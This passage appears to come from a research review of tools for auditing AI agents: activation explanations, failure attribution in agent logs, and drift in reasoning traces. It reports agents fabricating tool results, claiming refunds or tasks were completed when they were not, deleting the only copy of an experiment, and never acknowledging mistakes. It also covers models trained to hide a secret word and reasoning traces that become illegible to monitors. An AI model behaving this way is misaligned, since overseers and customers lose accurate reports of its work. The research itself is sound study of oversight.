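Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from real explanations. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short, true accounts of things like the topic or what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A judging model had to pick the true account using either the transcript or the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation.

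Some rivals are easy to reject without any evidence, for example because all of them share an odd edit. Denamganaï therefore ran the judge again with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that result as a floor. The final measure is how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right evidence closes:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A score of 1 means that the true account always ranks above its rivals. The explanations of Qwen's activations raise the score from a baseline of 0.563 to 0.615, about 12% of the possible improvement.

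| Evidence (Qwen) | Wording of the true account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| Explanation | Original | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Explanation | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

For Gemma, the gain from explanations was about 25%. It was 19% with an activation oracle and at most 7% with the logit lens, two other ways of turning the same activations into text.

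The judge did much better when the rivals were true accounts of *other* conversations, scoring 0.857 from Qwen's explanations and 0.970 from the transcript. Guessing would score about 0.5. The explanations were good enough to identify which conversation they came from, but rarely to tell whether a particular statement about it was true. Denamganaï had predicted this result, because explanations are never trained to rule out a nearly correct alternative.

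The comparison is somewhat biased against the explanations. Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model reading the transcript had already rejected, so a near-perfect score from the transcript was almost guaranteed. The explanations also came from a single activation, which may not hold every detail of the conversation in a usable form. A general-purpose probe on the same activation gained only 17% with the original wording, and its 5% gain with paraphrases could be chance. An auditor who has the transcript also doesn't need an NLA to learn what it contains. The result still matters because claims about the transcript's contents are the easiest to get right, and the explanations get many of them wrong.

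### A hint that the explanations never mentioned

The transcript often can't show why a model gave an answer, so Denamganaï built a test around that question. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning, both with and without planted hints such as a professor's opinion or a piece of grading code.

If Qwen chose B without a hint and D when the professor favoured D, the hint had caused its answer. For comparison, Denamganaï showed Qwen the same question with the professor favouring B, which it would have chosen anyway. In both transcripts, the model picks the letter the professor suggests. Telling the two cases apart requires the run without the hint, which none of the readers saw.

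Using the activation just before the model wrote its answer letter, a probe could partly distinguish answers that the hint had caused from those it hadn't. Given one answer of each kind, the probe scored the hint-caused one higher about 73% of the time for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. For Gemma, it did so 87% of the time on one set of questions and 76% on the other.

None of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations at that position, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the moment of answering. No reader of the explanations closed more than 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

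In this test, the probe's numerical output was more useful than the text explanations. But the probe needed labelled examples, which Denamganaï could make only because he already suspected the hints. He also chose the token position where the probe worked best, so explanations at other positions might have mentioned the hint. It is also unclear what the probe detected. It may have been the model's uncertainty about its answer, which would make a hint more likely to change that answer.

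### Predicting the effect of a change

Planted hints are a narrow test because the experimenter chooses the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in mostly real conversations and then worked out what caused it. Their procedure, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
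2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways, usually 10 to 15 of them, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judging model checks whether these experiments support the proposed cause.

One user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which ends with this line:

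`return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;`

With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat 10 as an upper limit without doing the arithmetic.

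Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test tools for reading activations. They gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and had it estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The predictor used either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The scores below cover 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates an edit with a substantial effect above one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

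| Predictor | Transcript alone | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or reading more tokens made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model revise the instructions for each tool overnight, but the tools still did not help.

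The likely reason is that the explanations left out the connection between cause and effect. They usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour itself. But among the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's explanations included an explicit statement of the causal link for only three, or 0.6%. Searching the explanations of every token, not only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

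The NLA's explanations made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

In one case, the explanations helped. A user had pasted code decompiled from machine code, and Gemma wrongly described the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Claude had to predict whether Gemma would say the same if shown the expression alone, without signs that it was decompiled. Throughout Gemma's answer, the explanations mentioned preventing optimization but never decompiled code, which suggested that Gemma had memorized a link between the expression and preventing optimization. Claude raised its probability that Gemma would repeat the claim from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat it.

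In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The activation explanations were about naming examples of famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, Claude wrongly concluded from this that changing the default would make no difference. When it had only the transcript, Claude had leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would matter.

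A developer who can edit the prompt and run the model again doesn't need such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues intend the test as a stand-in for cases where nobody can run the experiment, but it is imperfect because they kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. They also don't know how high a score is possible without running the edits. Still, if a tool doesn't help on this test, an auditor has little reason to trust it where nobody can check its answers.

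### Why the tools do better on altered models

In earlier studies, all three kinds of tool had helped auditors examine models that researchers had deliberately altered. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by where the cause of the behavior comes from. If developers train a model to hide the word "moon", the idea of the moon may be active when the model starts a reply about cooking. An auditor who looks for concepts absent from the conversation will soon notice it. Similarly, reward-model biases stood out in the explanations of a chocolate recipe because they had nothing to do with the recipe.

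Most natural mistakes come without such a clue. The words `max` and `min` were already in Gemma's prompt, so an auditor wouldn't be surprised to find them in an explanation. She would need to know that those names caused the mistake.

The unwanted Russian replies fit the first pattern, because the explanations mentioned Russian when the user had written in English. But Karvonen and colleagues doubt that anyone needed the explanations to find the cause. They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its five best hypotheses. Both models had finished training before the NLA research appeared. Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine of its ten lists. Opus 4.5 put it first in three and in the top three in six. For the calculator result that Opus 4.6 had ignored, both models named the right cause first every time.

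Karvonen and colleagues conclude that auditors usually have more trouble choosing between hypotheses than thinking of them. Their conclusion weakens the case for NLAs as a source of hypotheses, but people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, and they may have unintentionally emphasized the telling details. A list of hypotheses also doesn't show which one to investigate first. The explanations pointed specifically to the user's supposed native language, which could save time if each hypothesis is slow to check.

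### Knowledge the model can't state when asked

Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing found a more promising use in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026. A model that predicts text may pick up facts about the writer that it can't report in conversation. Bazzani and Mossing tested the small model Qwen3-8B on three such facts: the age group of a blogger, the period of an old book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that revealed the answer.

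Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen each question in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from the document. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the document. The explanations evidently made some of the information in the activations easier for the model to use.

However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with the documents alone than Qwen did with the explanations. An auditor who can use a stronger model may therefore get better results by having it read the original text. The explanations would be more valuable for auditing the most capable models, since no stronger reader exists, but this experiment doesn't show that they work for those models.

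Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations could expose invented results. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up the missing fact without admitting it. Some explanations described the results with phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations of honest transcripts were judged to describe invented results only about 1% of the time. Such explanations could help an online shop notice that its agent had invented a delivery date after a failed lookup. But the success rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

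Results on the same tasks suggest that an auditor could read a long transcript using fewer explanations if the NLA explained the average of several neighbouring activations instead of each one. When the task was to detect invented results, wider averages worked better until they extended beyond the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout it. When it was to detect a model's secret word, averaging worked worse, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply. The best width therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for, which she may not know in advance.

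### Making the explanations more accurate

False details are common enough to limit all these uses. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judging model split explanations into separate claims and compare each one with the text that the target model had read. For four released NLAs, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, so a reader could confirm few of them from the text. The share of false claims may be lower, because an unsupported claim can still be true of the model.

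The same explanations were informative enough that a judging model, using only an explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. However, when one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly described the text as revealing someone's real name but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two resemble "Grizzell" enough that they may have helped the reconstructor, but they would only mislead an auditor.

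When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate of false claims had stayed flat in Anthropic's training.

They traced part of the problem to how the standard reward treats partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to east or west. The reconstructor has to guess one direction. If both its guess and the activation have length 1, the squared error is 0 when they match, 4 when they are opposite and 2 when they are at right angles. Without the explanation, any of the four guesses has an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. With it, guessing east still gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the explanation does not raise the verbalizer's reward even though it is true and informative.

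Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, an explanation that rules out north now helps the reconstructor. Compared with their standard NLAs, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The explanations stayed about as useful for most of the prediction tasks. This is progress, but most claims still had no support in the text. The new reward doesn't directly favour true statements either, and automated judges made all the measurements.

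Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judging model compared each explanation with the preceding text and several possible continuations, then rewarded correct claims and penalized false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the verbalizer's explanations vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one's mentioned only an academic event, "likely university setting". When they applied the reward only in the last 50 of 550 rounds, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate and the explanations only slightly vaguer.

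But the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's internal state. This method could therefore teach an NLA to give the right number of days in the kettle case without making "suspicion of abuse" any more reliable. It could also make that phrase more convincing, since readers may trust a doubtful claim more when the details around it are correct.

More training doesn't always improve explanations. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and detection of secret words improved for most of the training, but the explanations became worse at indicating a book's period or the method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could therefore get a worse tool for some audits.

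In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. However, Denamganaï's probe recovered some of that information for hints, which counts against their suggestion as a general account. At least in that case, the activations contained more information than the explanations expressed.

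### Matching the evidence to the question

An auditor of the refund agent has several questions, and activation explanations are a good place to start for only some of them:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Is the agent representing something that nobody expected? | Activation explanations, read for themes that recur |
| Which dates did the agent receive from the order system? | The transcript |
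| In which of 10,000 cases did the agent represent the customer as a likely cheat? | A probe trained on labelled cases |
| Did an old complaint cause this refusal? | An experiment that removes the complaint and reruns the case |

A recurring theme in the explanations deserves the most attention when nothing in the case accounts for it. If the explanations of a routine refund keep mentioning fraud and the file contains no hint of it, the auditor has found something she probably wouldn't have searched for. If the file did contain fraud warnings, she would learn only that the agent had processed them.

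A probe will need examples with reliable labels, and the auditor may have to run experiments to get them.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a record format that combines sentences with fixed fields to discourage readers from trusting an explanation too much. One field holds the words that identify an activation, and another holds claims about what the activation does, with every untested claim marked as a hypothesis. The format would prevent an accurate remark about repeated complaints from lending credibility to an untested remark about abuse. Šekrst and Geld also want developers to publish how often the checkable claims are wrong.

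To test the remark about abuse, an engineer could delete it from the explanation and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the remark. If it does, she can push the agent's activation away from the reconstruction that includes the remark and see whether the agent refuses less often.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic or steered the activations directly, the signs in NLA explanations that a model suspected a test changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that this state might represent artificial wording or a familiar test format, and that the same changes would affect it in the same way.

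The shop can submit the same refund request once as an obvious test and once as a realistic order and compare the agent's decisions, so it may not need to know what the agent believes.

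## Finding the faulty step in a long agent log

Before it decides on a refund, an agent may search for the order, read the policy, ask for photographs and summarize its own earlier work. The transcript can run to hundreds of messages and tool results, and the mistake behind a wrong outcome may come long before anything looks wrong. In a longer version of the kettle case, the log might include these invented steps:

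| Step | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Order system | ordered: 20 Feb; delivered: 3 Mar |
| 5 | Agent | "The kettle reached the customer on 20 February." |
| 19 | Agent's summary of steps 1–18 | "Confirmed delivery on 20 February. Photographs received." |
| 33 | Agent | "Delivery was 36 days ago, and the policy allows 30." |
| 41 | Email to the customer | "Unfortunately, your request falls outside our refund window." |

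The only misreading is in step 5. The summary repeats the wrong date and adds the word "confirmed", and the later steps follow correctly from that. An auditor working backwards from the email will find correct arithmetic and an accurate statement of the policy, and won't see the error until she compares step 5 with step 4. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in which the steps after an early wrong decision tend to stay coherent and reinforce it.

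*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. After making one, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never acknowledged the mistake. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Rejected commands and repeated actions were common, but they usually followed from an earlier mistake in reasoning or planning, so an engineer who starts with these visible errors will often need to look further back in the log. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

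About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. For those, no one step is the right answer.

### A process that looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

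In the first study, people gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, though the browser had added only two.

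People found the full log long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a paragraph with phrases linked to screenshots. The third was a specification that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers |
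|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Linked paragraph | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The flowchart emphasized the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. However, each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap, and the figures for wrong answers are based on only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

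In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with one that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary one (3.6).

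The ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A form for the kettle case would have the same problem if software filled it in from step 19, because "delivery date confirmed ✓" would repeat the misreading and make it look more official. The entry would have to come from a source other than the agent's account, such as the order system.

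### Naming the responsible step

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the kettle log, this is step 5.

An early benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Models could often name the agent at fault but seldom the faulty step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 named the right agent in 38% to 60% of runs. It named the right step in 22% to 30% of runs from automatically generated systems and only 3% from hand-built ones. *TRAIL* (2025), another early benchmark, includes a detailed classification of errors. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL has 841 labelled errors in 148 logs, and its strictest score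 requires both the right location and the right type of error. Its logs use OpenTelemetry, a standard format that records a program's work as separate events.

Scores on Who&When have risen a lot since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested several ways of reading the logs with the same language model. With the open model GLM-5.2, the results were:

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
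|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Read step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Keep halving the log | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, works in stages:

1. It links related events, such as a tool request and its result, or a number and a later calculation that uses it.
2. It lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
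3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and which later steps relied on it.
4. It compares the candidates and asks whether correcting each one would have rescued the run.

In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the eleventh-place film instead, and step 19 gave the total as five rather than six. DeFA followed the links from step 12 to 16 to 19, so it could compare the table with the agent's reading of it and identify step 16 as the faulty step.

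The same model read the same logs in every row of the table, so the improvement came from how its reading was organized. Deng and colleagues also found that removing the links between causes and effects lowered accuracy even when the list of candidate steps stayed the same. Typed events still depend on prose, because a language model has to read the prose to find many of these links. Some of that reading would be unnecessary if the log recorded which earlier result each step used.

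The improvement is also much smaller if a near miss counts. Reading the whole log at once was off by exactly one step in 29% of runs, and it was nearly as accurate as DeFA when any answer within three steps counted as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was slightly more accurate than DeFA by that measure. The scores for finding the exact step may therefore overstate how much DeFA helps an engineer who looks at the steps around a flagged one, though software that edits a step automatically does need the exact one.

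*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports that models attribute failures significantly better when the log includes everything the agents received and produced. This makes sense, because a reader can't tell that step 5 misread step 4 if the log omits step 4. Replaying parts of the run improved attribution further.

None of these studies isolates the effect of timestamps, which would probably matter most when several agents work at once. The studies also don't compare how many faults developers find when the same run is shown as prose and as typed events.

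### Planted errors leave clues

Building a benchmark from natural failures is slow because people have to agree on the faulty step. *Who&When Pro* avoids this by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introducing an error, so its builders know which step is wrong. It contains 12,326 failed runs. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80% of the time, compared with 70% for reading the whole log at once.

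Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason to distrust such scores. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and had it score each step separately, so it couldn't detect contradictions between steps. Yet it found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, where GPT-4.1 found it in 59%, and in 95% of another system's runs. Evidently the faulty steps were recognizable from their own words. In the game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

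Models trained on these labels can learn to rely on cues other than the error itself. Xu and Gao trained small models that scored almost 100% on the game runs, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when ordinary reasoning was added after the planted error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, lost only 4 points.

In another benchmark, with both planted and natural failures, a word classifier found 66% of the planted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Most natural failures came from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may partly explain the contrast.

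Xu and Gao also come close to testing whether prose helps models as it helps people. When they deleted the written reasoning from the game runs, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference for the two models they tested. Accuracy therefore depended on the content of the reasoning and not on its exact wording. But the mistake in these runs appears mainly in the reasoning, so deleting it removes much of the evidence. A fairer comparison would put the same claims into typed fields.

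### Having models read the logs

People wouldn't need to read long logs if models could reliably find the mistakes in them. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on natural failures. The best scores for finding the exact first mistake were 27% on failed software runs and 32% on failed terminal runs, which averaged about 30 steps, and 63% on biology runs, which averaged 10. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

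Rahman and colleagues conclude that models can recognize that a run failed much more easily than they can find where it failed. Their F1 scores, which fall with both missed failures and false alarms, support this less than they seem to. Slightly more than half of the software runs had failed, so labeling every run a failure would score 67.5. Only GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 69.9. On the terminal runs, the same strategy would score 85.7, compared with 88.2 for the best model.

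The models also made opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. A team that switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement in its agent.

Some failures are missed because agents report success when they have failed. For example, an agent might write that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and found that it made up almost half of all failures in simulated customer service for airlines and shops.

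Advani asked five models whether such tasks were complete. The score was the chance that a model would rate a false success as more likely to have failed than a true success, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.64. Models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of completion, but removing all the agent's prose and leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results didn't make them check the records properly. It raised the scores of three models and lowered those of two, by 0.07 at most.

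In another test, Advani gave models lists of software calls with no prose, and the best score was 0.54. This result can't settle whether structured logs are easier for models to judge, because the test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. The agent hadn't completed the task in either group, so a perfect judge would rate both as failures and score about 0.5.

A word-frequency classifier did much better on the customer-service runs. If staff could review only 10% of runs, it would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. But it needs labelled examples, and it was much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on shop cases, or the reverse. When the agent claims to have paid a refund, it is simpler for the shop to query the payment system once and check whether the payment exists.

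Specialized training may also help models locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels of correct and incorrect steps. They report that it found the first mistake more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate on a terminal benchmark was 90%, compared with 82% for a single attempt.

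A model's activations may hold more information about the faulty step than its answer does. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the faulty step in at most 14% of runs in one part of Who&When, while probes on its activations found it in 48%. However, the probes learned from labelled failures, and Xu and Gao's results show how easily a simple classifier can find a shortcut in such labels.

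Reading the full run is most useful for finding harms that nobody thought to list. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs the benchmark counted as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

The kettle agent got the delivery date wrong. Another agent might represent the date correctly and refuse the refund anyway, which would need a different fix. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of failure in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

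Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. They then inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible next position. The belief–action gap is the value it lost by not taking the best action given its estimated beliefs:

R = maxₐ′ E[v(a′)] − E[v(a)].

Here a is the action taken, a′ is any available action, v is the value of the result, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in.

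Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, where a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. If the agent assigned a 90% probability to the customer qualifying, granting the refund had an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and refusing had −0.8. The gap between the better option and the agent's choice is 1.6, so the engineer should look at how the agent turns facts into decisions. If the agent assigned a 90% probability to her not qualifying, refusing was the better option. The gap is then 0, and the engineer should look for a false belief.

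The average gap in the grid was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. The probes recovered the model's position less accurately after reasoning, so greater certainty about its position doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap. These figures are rough because Okcu and colleagues estimated values separately for the two conditions, so the scales may differ, and their values predicted only 45% of moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

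The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In three cases it walked into a wall, although it answered correctly, when queried separately, that the way was blocked. But a separate query can draw out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move, and three cases are only an illustration.

In a larger test, researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a move and asked it six questions about the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the trace, and where the text clearly stated a decision, the statement usually came more than 500 tokens after that.

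An engineer who checks only an agent's stated beliefs, even in an accurate belief table, would miss failures like the wall collisions.

Okcu and colleagues could still often change the model's move by adding a sentence to its reasoning that said its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in under 10% of cases. Pushing the model's activations towards a chosen move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than pushing them in a random direction. But the added sentence told the model which move to make, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting a factual belief would work as well.

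### Replaying the run

When a person or a model identifies a step as the cause of a failure, the diagnosis implies that the run would have succeeded without that mistake. An engineer can test this by rerunning the agent from that point with the mistake fixed. If step 5 used the wrong date, for example, the engineer can restore the run to the moment before step 5, correct the date and let the agent continue. Four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked to be able to return to a step, change it and continue from there.

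Replaying an agent's run takes more preparation than editing a reasoning trace, because the engineer has to restore the databases and tools too. If the agent can issue refunds, for example, she needs a copy of the payment system, or the test might send a real refund. As with a trace, she should run both the original and the corrected version several times.

Some replay methods examine only the agent's actions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies one to a customer-service benchmark that scores each run by the final state of a database. The method looks for the agent's earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most failures had no such change, because the agent had left something undone. In those cases, the method attributes the failure to the point where the agent gave up.

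The kettle refusal is a failure of this kind. It changes nothing in the payment system, and the shop could still pay the refund after step 41. An engineer who replayed the database changes would therefore find the refusal but miss the misreading at step 5. To find the misreading, the engineer has to change the text the agent reads and let the model decide again.

The engineer might rescue the run either by fixing the date at step 5 or by having the agent check the order record before it writes the summary at step 19. Step 5 better fits the definition of a decisive error, but it may not be the best place for a permanent fix. Agents can misread a date in many ways, and a new instruction about step 5 may prevent only some of them. An automatic check against the order system just before the decision would work regardless of what the agent had written earlier.

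## Whether text stays readable when models are trained for performance

The engineer can correct the date at step 5 because the agent keeps its notes in English. Ordinary training for correct answers doesn't require the notes to be in English. Developers also want shorter traces, and some researchers have replaced text with vectors. These pressures affect readability in different ways, and some studies have tried to train models to keep their text readable.

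### Reward for the answer alone

As Kambhampati and colleagues pointed out, the standard recipe for reasoning models rewards a trace only for leading to a correct answer. Suppose each of these invented traces leads the refund agent to the right decision 95% of the time:

- "Delivered 3 March, so 25 days have passed, and the limit is 30."
- "dlv 0303, 25<30 ok"
- "lamp 25 under under, good"

They all earn the same reward, though the last would tell a clerk almost nothing.

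Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate example solutions does. The proof only covers what training permits. In practice, a model that learned from human writing is under little pressure to abandon it if its existing habits already solve the task. Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems.

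One study trained three small models on school mathematics, using both answer-only reward and imitation. Other models tried to guess the answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, traces from answer-only training were harder to use than those from imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. These results fit the prediction that answer-only training makes traces harder for other models to use, but they cover only three models and one dataset.

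Repeated training runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at reading one another's text after answer-only training than after imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts differently, so even another run of the same model may interpret its text poorly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this effect, because models trained to imitate the same solutions should be able to read one another's text easily.

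One trained model wrote about the cost of a dog when it was calculating the cost of grooming the dog. A reader might miss this mismatch because the sentence is fluent. Larger models sometimes produce text that makes no sense to readers. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5, found by the evaluator METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably lowered performance, so the model was apparently using them.

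A trace can also become useless while remaining good English. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its traces short at each token to see how much the answer depended on the text, and asked another model whether the trace alone pointed to an answer. After training, the answer depended less on the text in 19 kinds of puzzle, and the trace alone pointed less clearly to an answer in 17. In matrix puzzles, for example, the model got better at answering while its traces shrank to vague plans.

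On the tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. The text had probably become vague because the model didn't need it. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

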